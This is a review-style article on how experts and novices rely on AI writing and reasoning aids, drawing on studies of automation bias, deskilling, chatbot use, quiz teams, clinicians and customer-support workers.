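# Reliance on AI writing and reasoning aids among experts and novices

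## What over-reliance means, and who counts as an expert

Reliance on AI is the extent to which people act on an AI system's output when they write, diagnose, calculate or decide. People who know a subject well may use the same system quite differently from people who are still learning it. For example, a consultant radiologist might recognise an ordinary pneumonia on a chest X-ray and dictate a report without ever opening the hospital AI tool's reading. A first-year trainee with the same image and tool might open the reading first and copy it into the report.

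Neither the consultant nor the trainee has clearly done anything wrong so far. The trainee's report is as good as the consultant's if the tool's reading is correct, but if the reading is wrong, the trainee has signed an error. If the tool has also marked a faint nodule that the consultant overlooked, the consultant should have looked at the tool's markings.

### Four outcomes

Judging whether someone relied well on an AI system requires knowing whether the output was right and whether the person accepted it, which gives four outcomes. The names in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experimental paper on AI advice.

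| | Person accepts the output | Person overrules the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental override) |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, or using AI where it gives no benefit. Under-reliance is rejecting, or never seeking, AI output that would have improved the result. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. "Right" has a fairly plain meaning for a diagnosis, but a drafted letter may be sound in one paragraph and false in the next, so its user can over-rely on one paragraph and under-rely on another.

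Reliance is different from trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

A high acceptance rate alone is not evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Ana accepts those 90 and overrules the ten wrong ones, so she ends with 100 correct. Ben also accepts 90 answers, but the ten he overrules were right, so he ends with 80 correct, fewer than the tool would have scored without him. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and it separately measures the loss from failing to tell good recommendations from bad. Ben follows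 the tool as often as an ideal user would, so his whole loss comes from choosing the wrong ten answers to overrule.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out another problem with counting acceptances, which is that people may agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia from a scan and then sees the same diagnosis on the tool's screen has not relied on the tool. Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. They can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who first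 estimates 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The two-step procedure also lets researchers define outcomes more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. Keeping the right answer despite wrong advice is correct self-reliance. A person who starts with a wrong answer can switch to correct advice (correct AI reliance) or keep the wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). This classification excludes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

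Which count is used matters a good deal when comparing beginners with experts. A trainee who holds a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it has over-relied under the looser count but not under the stricter one. Beginners start out wrong more often, so the looser count can make them look more credulous than they are. Raees and Papangelis found the field evenly split, with ten studies using each approach. They also found that 20 of the 22 papers used a procedure in which people answer first and then see the advice. Because participants see the advice whether or not they ask for it, this procedure cannot identify consultants who would never open the tool.

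### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against other evidence, and it often leads to over-reliance. The idea developed in aviation research in the 1990s, as flight computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in computerised "glass" cockpits, described automated cues serving as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot reads the computer's message and doesn't check the instruments.

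The habit leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, in effect treating the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Omissions are easy to overlook when discussing AI advice, because there is no output to accept or reject.

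In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka tested whether omissions were more than ordinary inattention. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six false instructions. Students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions.

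Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. An aid can raise the total score and still cause errors that hardly anyone makes without it. The aided students also underestimated the device. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, so people can fail to check a tool even when they underrate it.

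Mosier and colleagues found the same kinds of error among professional pilots as among undergraduates. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis and may reflect existing differences between the pilots. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. In a second experiment, Skitka gave some students a partner to help watch the instruments, but this reduced neither kind of error.

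Over-reliance can come from a lack of knowledge as well as from automation bias. A trainee may check each line of an AI's answer carefully and still miss an error because they don't know enough to recognize it. Learning more about the subject would help that trainee much more than extra vigilance would. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do.

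### Offloading and the loss of skill

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) lists recall, reasoning and synthesis among the work that people hand over. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes offloading a piece of reasoning from offloading the judgement of whether that reasoning is good enough. A doctor who lets a system rank the possible diagnoses has offloaded reasoning. If the doctor also stops asking whether the ranking fits the patient, they have offloaded the judgement too and given up the only protection against a wrong ranking.

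Offloading may have effects that outlast the task, and medical writers have settled on three terms for them. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, *The Lancet*, 2025) presents the three together. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) gives fuller definitions, taken from a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues.

- **Deskilling** is losing a skill one already had, through lack of practice. The word has another sense, which El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, also give: a fall in the level of skill that a task requires. A job can become easier in that sense while everyone who does it stays as able as before.
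- **Never-skilling** is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training.
- **Mis-skilling** is learning the tool's errors, so that a person repeats them when reasoning alone. It can happen at any stage of a career.

Never-skilling bears directly on over-reliance because, as Quinn observes, learners without the foundations have no independent way to check a plausible answer. Quinn grants that the argument is theoretical. It rests on what psychologists know about practice and effort, and on some early signs from outside medicine.

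### Who counts as an expert

Domain expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the task. Tool experience is how long and how much a person has used AI systems. Perceived expertise is how expert people believe they are. People often have a high level of one and a low level of another, so a study that measures only one may reveal little about the others.

Years of practice and job title are the easiest measures of domain expertise to record, but they are crude. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, note that colleagues can tell a highly competent practitioner from a mediocre one with the same years of experience. Field studies of experts therefore usually rely on peer judgement. Chess has a better measure, a rating computed from wins and losses, and some studies use a test score or a record of outcomes. A stricter standard is to compare professionals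 with the best statistical formula that uses the same information. A clinician who easily outperforms novices can still do worse than the formula, and so count as an expert in one study and a poor judge in another.

Researchers usually measure tool experience by asking people about it. Quinn cites a survey of 508 dental students in which 67.4 per cent were familiar with general AI tools but only 34.7 per cent understood the uses of AI in dentistry. Being familiar with a chatbot does not mean someone knows the subject, and a professor of dentistry may never have used one.

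Perceived expertise comes from self-ratings, which can mislead because people may feel sure of poor judgments. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each candidate. He later named this the illusion of validity.

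Much of the research on reliance has studied novices, so it offers little support for general claims about how specialists treat AI output. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed tested lay people or online crowd workers. About 45 per cent of the papers set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew, and the studies mostly relied on users' own reports of their skill with AI and treated that skill as fixed.

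Even a good measure of domain expertise describes how well someone does a particular task more than it describes the person. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule among professionals. Greengrass similarly says that an individual clinician's reasoning is more or less vulnerable depending on the novelty of the case, workload and fatigue.

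### Familiar cases and unfamiliar ones

A task is familiar when it is so like earlier ones that the person recognises the answer without working it out. The classic evidence comes from chess, where researchers estimated that masters remember 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and see a good move without calculating every line of play. The psychologist Herbert Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

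In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' service, about decisions they had made under pressure in difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the officer had matched the situation to a familiar type and done what that type called for. Most officers did not feel that they had decided anything. The result is more convincing because the interviewers first probed for deliberate comparison of options, and turned to other accounts only when they could not find it.

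These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises the kind of situation and one plausible action comes to mind. The expert runs through the action mentally to see whether it would work, adjusts it if it has a flaw, and moves to the next most plausible action only if adjustment fails.

The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, on a scale the local crews had never met. Officers there deliberated between options, or had to construct new ones, at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. So experts do turn to analysis when recognition fails. But the officers at the pumping station also had more time and mostly decided in groups, so the unfamiliar scale of the fire may not fully explain the difference. All the data are also recollections, and the researchers did not formally check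 whether different coders would classify them the same way.

Part of expertise is noticing when a case is no longer familiar. One officer in the study was directing water at what looked like the seat of a house fire, but the water had too little effect, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order. Sánchez similarly describes clinical expertise as movement between rapid recognition and deliberate checking.

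Researchers long disputed how far to trust expert intuition. Klein had spent his career admiring experts, while Kahneman had documented their mistakes, of which there were many. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, mechanical prediction beat the professionals' judgement in 63, roughly tied with it in 65 and lost in eight. When the two men tried to set out their differences, they found few. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Neonatal nurses who sense an infection before the blood test shows it meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks do not meet the first, however much experience they have.

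Kahneman and Klein hold that sound and baseless intuitions feel the same, so confidence is a poor guide to which intuitions to trust. A radiologist who has read thousands of pneumonia cases, and later learned which readings were correct, has good reason to read the next ordinary case without the AI tool. When the same radiologist sees a rare disease for the third time, the first impression may come just as fast and feel just as certain, but it rests on far less experience and feedback.

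## Deciding whether to ask the AI at all

At work, people often have to open an AI tool, type a question and read the reply, and they can choose not to. A consultant radiologist, for example, might dictate a report without opening the AI tool's reading. Most experiments on reliance could not record that choice.

One way to understand the choice is as a comparison of costs. Doing the task alone takes a certain amount of time. Using a chatbot takes the time to write the prompt, plus the wait for the reply, plus the time to read and check it. Asking saves time only when

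time alone > prompting + waiting + reading and checking

Suppose that prompting the AI, waiting and reading the answer take 90 seconds. A pharmacist who can recall a standard dose in ten seconds loses 80 seconds by asking. A student who would need four minutes with a reference book saves two and a half minutes, but only by trusting the answer. If the student then checks the dose in the book, asking has added 90 seconds. Knowing the subject therefore shortens both the time needed to work without the AI and the time needed to check its answer.

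Besides saving time, people may ask the AI to spare themselves effort or to get a better answer. The pharmacist might gladly spend 80 seconds if a wrong dose could kill someone.

### Simple tasks with a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured these costs in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. They wrote 24 tasks that people could do alone in under five minutes, in pairs of an easy and a harder version. One easy task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder version was to add seven numbers. Other tasks asked for another word for "enjoy", a one-sentence summary or a thank-you message.

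In the first study, 498 American adults did four tasks each, with an optional GPT-4o chatbot just below the answer box. They used it on 47 per cent of all tasks and 38 per cent of the easy ones. A separate sample, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33 per cent of all tasks and 20 per cent of the easy ones. Almost nobody in that sample wanted AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21 per cent of the people who had to answer the question used it. When people had to give another word for "enjoy", 54 per cent used it.

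This gap does not prove that individuals misjudge their own habits, because the researchers did not compare each person's prediction with that person's behaviour. Differences between the two measures probably also widen the gap. The prediction question made people choose between working independently and working with AI, whereas in the task the researchers counted a single prompt as AI use, even if someone typed it out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had.

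The second study tested whether the chatbot saved time or effort. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with the chatbot, and asked 600 people to predict how much time and effort the tasks would take. Participants rated their own effort from 1 to 7.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
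| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People were about right on how long they would need by themselves, but working with the AI took twice as long as they expected. Writing prompts took 48.7 seconds on average and dealing with the replies took 37.6, which is practically all of the 86.2-second total, so a faster model would apparently have made little difference. On the easy tasks, people took longer with the AI (70.2 seconds) than alone (60.2 seconds).

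The average saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and the effect varied widely between tasks. AI made six tasks faster and five slower. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 on rewriting a long passage. It added 35 seconds when people had to name the colour that white and black make, and 31 when they had to name one Olympic medallist. AI can save more time than prompting takes when the task is a long piece of writing, but usually not when it needs only a one-word answer.

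Yu and colleagues call much of this AI use inefficient. They are right about time on the easy tasks, but their case is weaker for effort, since people assigned to use AI found 17 of the 24 tasks less demanding than people who worked alone did. In the first study, where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort (2.11 against 1.99). But people may well turn to a chatbot when they find a task hard, so the random assignment gives better evidence. The time comparison also leaves out a small difference in quality, because the researchers first discarded wrong and poor answers, which were 4.7 per cent of those produced alone and 2.3 per cent of those produced with AI. Spending ten more seconds for less effort and a slightly lower risk of error isn't obviously a bad choice. Expecting to save a lot of time is a clearer mistake, and many participants who used AI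 gave speed as their reason.

Using the chatbot also made people more likely to use it again. In the third study, 592 people were assigned to do two tasks alone, two tasks with AI, or a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. Starting alone did not reduce AI use compared with the questionnaire group. One participant reported using AI "because it was there." The choice came straight after the first tasks, so the effect could be inertia that fades within the hour.

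The researchers did not select these participants for expertise, and the delay came from typing into a chat window. A tool that displays its reading of a scan beside the image needs almost no prompting, though someone still has to check the reading. The results also provide little evidence about longer professional work. Yu and colleagues mention a finding on such work by the evaluation group METR, that early-2025 AI slowed experienced software developers by 19 per cent.

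Participants also had little to lose by asking. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested people on questions for which the AI's advice was always wrong. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones led people to seek and follow the advice less often and to answer more accurately. People at work, with more at stake, may therefore be choosier than online participants about when to ask. But higher stakes could make people ask more often when the AI is usually right, since asking would then help them answer correctly.

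### Confidence, attitudes and thinking style

How capable people feel also affects whether they ask. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 American adults plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and offered ten dollars for the most complete plan of each. Participants could press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand. They asked for it on 81 per cent of the plans, with 126 participants asking every time and 16 never asking.

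Participants asked the AI for advice less often if they were more confident in their own planning, and more often if they were more confident in the AI. Those who often used AI in daily life were not detectably more likely to ask, although they followed its advice somewhat more closely once they had it.

The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. People who declined the advice included that step in 30 per cent of their plans, compared with 15 per cent for people who asked for advice. So asking seems to have discouraged people from thinking about what the advice had left out. But the plans of those who declined covered 27 per cent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55 per cent for those who asked. By that measure, many of the people who declined were under-relying on the AI.

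Both comparisons are weakened because participants chose for themselves whether to ask. Someone in a hurry might skip the advice and also write a short plan. GPT-4 scored the plans, and may have given higher scores to those that drew on its own text.

Perceived expertise predicted who would go without the AI, but there was little sign that it identified the people who could do well without it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that those who declined help had some insight into how well they were doing, because their confidence rose with the completeness of their plans. However, the estimate was so imprecise that there may have been no relationship. Among those who asked for help, the more confident people produced slightly less complete plans.

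Thinking style predicts AI use less well. Yu and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought, by asking people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" described them. They expected people who enjoy thinking to use AI less, but found no effect. A favourable attitude to AI did predict more use. In a separate sample, people who disliked thinking expected AI to save them more time, so the trait may affect people's beliefs about AI without much changing how often they use it.

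Need for cognition is also a poor measure of whether someone thinks intuitively or analytically. A person may love hard problems and still go with the first answer that comes to mind. An expert's quick recognition of a case is a separate matter, because it comes from practice in one subject. The fire officers who recognised what to do at most of their decision points may have been slow and deliberate about decisions outside their work. Neither experiment tested whether intuitive people skip AI more often than analytical ones, and the null result for need for cognition doesn't answer that question.

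### Experts who could mute the AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. The players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, which the tournament's entrants had built on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their accuracy on the questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. Those models are now old, and a team with today's models would presumably have less reason to silence its AI teammates.

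In the first of the game's two kinds of question, a moderator reads out clues that start hard and get easier, and any player, human or AI, can buzz in to answer. A correct answer earns ten points, while a wrong interruption loses five and shuts the whole team out of the question. An AI teammate can buzz in on its own, so the humans need to decide whether to let it play before anyone sees its answer. They can mute it at the start of a game or between questions, and it then stays muted until the game ends.

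One AI buzzed during an early clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AIs at other times, or never. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting. They captured 79 per cent of the points available to an imaginary team that knew in advance what every AI would do. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Teams also muted more on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them active on literature and military history. The estimates are partly guesswork, because when an AI interrupts with a wrong answer, no one can know whether a human teammate would have got the question right.

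Choosing when to mute an AI was harder, and teams did it at the best moment only 9 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of cases they muted too late, after the AI might already have lost them points. This is over-reliance, but some of it was unavoidable because a team can't learn that an AI is unreliable until it has seen the AI make some mistakes. In the remaining 18 per cent they muted too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. Only one team lost points by muting, a strong team that muted too readily and missed correct answers from its AIs.

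Designers can also leave the decision to the software by building an AI that gives advice only on some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, 2026) reports an experiment on financial decisions in which selective advice increased acceptance among people who saw themselves as experts and tended to reduce it among those who did not.

For the second kind of question in the tournament, the same players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw the answers of both AI teammates, muted or not, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for a randomly chosen AI. Their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, more than the 77.6 per cent they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

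The players rarely misjudged when to rely on an AI. When they were wrong and an AI had the right answer, they failed to take it 3.9 per cent of the time (under-reliance). They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7 per cent of the time (over-reliance).

The under-reliance rate of 3.9 per cent is so low partly because the players usually knew when they were guessing. In about four-fifths of the cases where they could have under-relied, they were unsure of their first answer, and they then missed the AI's correct answer only 1.1 per cent of the time. When they were confident and wrong, they missed it 16.9 per cent of the time. Players did worst in the 31 cases where one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 2.0 per cent when neither AI agreed with them. With so few cases the exact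 figure is uncertain, but the difference is very large. Someone who asks an AI to confirm a first impression also risks keeping a wrong answer because the AI agrees with it.

Agreement between the two AIs also strongly influenced the players. They switched to the correct answer 82 per cent of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45 per cent of the time when only one did. The confidence scores were little help, and players who relied on them to choose between answers were right about half the time. Explanations that cited specific clues made players 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, and those features had little to do with whether the answer was right.

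Players got better with practice at picking the right AI when the AIs disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the rounds.

Teams with middling quiz skill struck the best balance in relying on the AIs, while one strong team relied on them too little and one weak team too much. This is only weak evidence for the familiar view that experts are stubborn and novices credulous, because there were just nine teams, all made up of experienced players. Gor and colleagues also report that high-skill players were better at judging the AIs than low-skill players, which points the other way. The tournament doesn't settle how skill affects reliance, but it shows that skilled people can rely on AI too little or too much.

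### When clinicians consult AI

For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 primary care physicians in the Netherlands and the United States during the first half of 2025. The physicians said they consulted large language models, the technology behind chatbots, about complex or rare cases, or when they felt something was missing from their assessment. One Dutch doctor had a 60-year-old patient who was plainly ill enough for hospital, but the doctor had no idea why. With the patient's consent, the doctor described the case to a model, which suggested a rare systemic disease. The doctor checked a guidebook and found that the model was right.

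Others asked about blood results that didn't fit the symptoms, or wanted a second opinion in case they had settled on a diagnosis too early. One used AI instead of sending a written question to a hospital specialist, who could take days to reply. The alternative to asking an AI is often asking someone else, so the time that takes should also count when deciding whether to use AI.

As well as using AI for hard cases, the same doctors used it for plenty of dull work, such as averaging a patient's untidy list of blood pressure readings or drafting an appeal to an insurer that had refused to pay for a scan. Several had AI software that listened to consultations and wrote the notes. They could do all of this themselves, but, as with a rare disease, it took a long time without help.

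At least one physician saw no reason to use AI for messages to colleagues, because they took only 15 to 30 seconds to write and AI would not have made the exchange more efficient. Other physicians avoided AI-written messages because the tone was wrong, or took on the extra work of rereading every draft because the model sometimes changed the meaning while polishing the style.

Less experienced doctors gave similar reasons. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training to become general practitioners. Fourteen used AI for ideas, such as possible diagnoses in ambiguous cases, and nine used it to check an assessment they had already made. One trainee said that a hospital doctor can simply call a senior physician, but a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Six still took uncertain cases to colleagues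 or trainers.

Checking an existing assessment takes longer than relying on it, so these trainees spent extra time to get reassurance. Nine of the 17 recognised that the reassurance could be false, because a model may sound certain and still be wrong. The quiz players' trouble with an AI that made the same mistake they did suggests that this worry is justified.

The trainees found AI useful when they were unsure, but nine of them relied on their own medical knowledge to judge its answers. A doctor who knows little about a disease has the most to gain from asking about it but is also the least able to spot a bad reply. Looking up the answer in a guideline solves the problem but takes up some of the time saved.

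Some people avoid AI for reasons that have little to do with time or difficulty. Rebecca Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 practitioners and closely involved researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Interviewees worried about invented facts and about who would be responsible for errors. One said that lawyers had become so wary that it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another occasionally used AI for brainstorming but believed in "authoring everything I write myself".

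All these interviews record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. Super and colleagues included only physicians who had already used a language model, and every trainee in the German study used AI. Both studies therefore leave out doctors who never use AI, and those doctors might give quite different reasons.

### Familiar cases

A specialist who recognises a case at once saves little time by asking an AI. Specialists may therefore skip AI on familiar cases, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

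The closest evidence on whether people choose to ask the AI comes from *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 qualitative studies of clinicians. In two of the studies, clinicians valued AI recommendations more for cases they had little experience with. In four, some clinicians were so confident in their own judgement that they ignored the AI completely. Two studies reported that senior clinicians' reliance on intuition set them apart from juniors.

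Several of the studies also found that clinicians relied on intuition when they knew the patient. A nurse who saw the same patients every day said, "we just kind of know when somebody is, like, not doing well". Clinicians thought AI could help more on night shifts, when they were looking after patients they didn't know. But knowing a patient is different from being familiar with their condition. A family doctor may be baffled by a new rash on someone they have known for 20 years, while a radiologist may instantly recognise pneumonia in a person they have never met.

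The review covers tools that calculate risks, such as the chance of sepsis, from data in a patient's record. It excludes chatbots and tools that analyze images. Many of the tools were prototypes that clinicians tried on sample cases. Some of the others sent alerts automatically, and ignoring an alert is a different decision from not opening a tool.

The experiments don't show whether experts skip AI on familiar tasks. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study used a chatbot on more than a third of easy tasks such as adding 27 and 56, so familiarity alone is not enough to make people skip AI. However, these participants weren't professionals at work and had little to lose. The quiz players were experts, but their questions were deliberately difficult, and muting an AI silenced it for the rest of the game, so they couldn't skip it on easy questions and bring it back for hard ones.

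In a direct test, specialists would rate how familiar each case was, then choose whether to use an AI tool on it. The test would also need to record the tool's output for the cases where they didn't use it, so that researchers could distinguish harmless skipping from under-reliance.

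## How much the help adds for novices and for experts

The benefit of an AI tool is the difference between how well someone does a task with it and how well they would have done the same task without AI. Suppose a diagnostic tool raises a trainee's score from 60 correct answers in 100 to 80, and a consultant's from 90 to 91. The tool has added 20 correct answers for the trainee and one for the consultant. The consultant still does better, but the gap between them has shrunk from 30 correct answers to 11.

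AI tends to narrow the gap between novices and experts when it supplies knowledge that experts already have. But experts keep an advantage when users have to decide what the AI should do and then judge whether it has done it.

### Passing on what the best workers do

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support workers for a company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. Their chats with customers averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to technical documents, and workers could edit or ignore its suggestions.

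The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers. The best support workers tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution. With the assistant, a new worker could see the kind of question an experienced colleague would have asked.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Gains were also largest among people in their first month, and there were none among those with more than a year in the job. In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gains at 14 per cent overall and 34 per cent for novices, and later papers still quote those figures.

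New workers also improved faster with the assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

Managers chose who got the assistant and when, and the workers they chose were already resolving more problems than the rest. To account for this, the researchers compared each worker's results before and after getting the assistant, while allowing for the improvement that comes with time in the job. In a small pilot, the company gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers, chosen at random, and the results were similar.

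There is some evidence that the weaker workers were picking up the stronger ones' habits. The similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 once they had the assistant, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Workers who followed its suggestions most in their first month gained close to 25 per cent in productivity, compared with 10 per cent for those who followed them least. But some workers may have followed the suggestions more because they found them more useful, so following them may not explain the whole difference.

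The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers see what workers could do without it. During these outages, people who had been using the assistant finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first got it. Workers were hardly any faster if the outage came a month after they got the assistant, but they were clearly faster after three months. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept any gain.

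This suggests that workers had learned something from the suggestions. However, they saved more time during outages than the 10 to 15 per cent they saved when the assistant was working, and it would be odd if losing it made them faster. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been easier. The researchers also knew only the length of these chats, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved.

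### Why the best support workers gained little or did worse

The most skilled workers in the same study had small but statistically significant falls in the share of problems they resolved and in customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they sent its adequate replies instead of taking the time to write better ones. The second explanation would be a case of over-reliance. The best workers did increase their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they had the least to gain.

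*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses and a different likely cause in a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Taobao's support staff handle several chats at once about refunds, returns and repairs. The AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. The researchers divided staff into fifths by their earlier customer ratings, then compared staff with and without access to the assistant within each fifth.

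| Effect of access to the assistant | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which staff used it | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Dissatisfied customers | −21.5 percentage points | +7.0 percentage points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change | +0.9 percentage points |

The tendency of unusually high ratings to fall the next month cannot explain these losses, because the staff without the assistant had started with equally high ratings.

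The top staff used the assistant about half as often as the weakest staff and followed its suggestions less, so Ni and colleagues doubt that over-reliance caused the fall in quality. Based on message logs, the cause seems to be how top staff divided their attention. When they used the assistant, they spent about 24 per cent more time away in other chats, took 8.6 per cent longer to reply, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. They may have used the time saved on one diagnosis to start on another customer. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that quality fell, because the increase in time away was only marginally significant and the researchers could not randomise how staff switched between chats.

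### Doctors outside their speciality

Doctors treating a stroke caused by a blocked artery must decide quickly whether to dissolve the clot with drugs, remove it mechanically or give standard medical treatment. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. Neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians first helped turn treatment guidelines into four reasoning steps for the model to follow. Novices using it would therefore get some of the specialists' method along with its recommendation.

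Twelve physicians made treatment decisions for cases drawn from 161 patients. The researchers randomly chose which cases came with the model's recommendation and reasoning. Judged against the hospital team's final decision, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent without the model to 88.6 per cent with it.

Junior doctors who did not specialise in stroke improved most with AI, from 60.0 to 84.6 per cent accuracy. Senior non-specialists and junior stroke specialists were both 66.7 per cent accurate without AI, and improved to 85.0 and 83.3 per cent respectively.

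The experts' gains were not statistically significant. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, meaning the experts were already so accurate that they had little room to improve. That is plausible, but the study included only two experts, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

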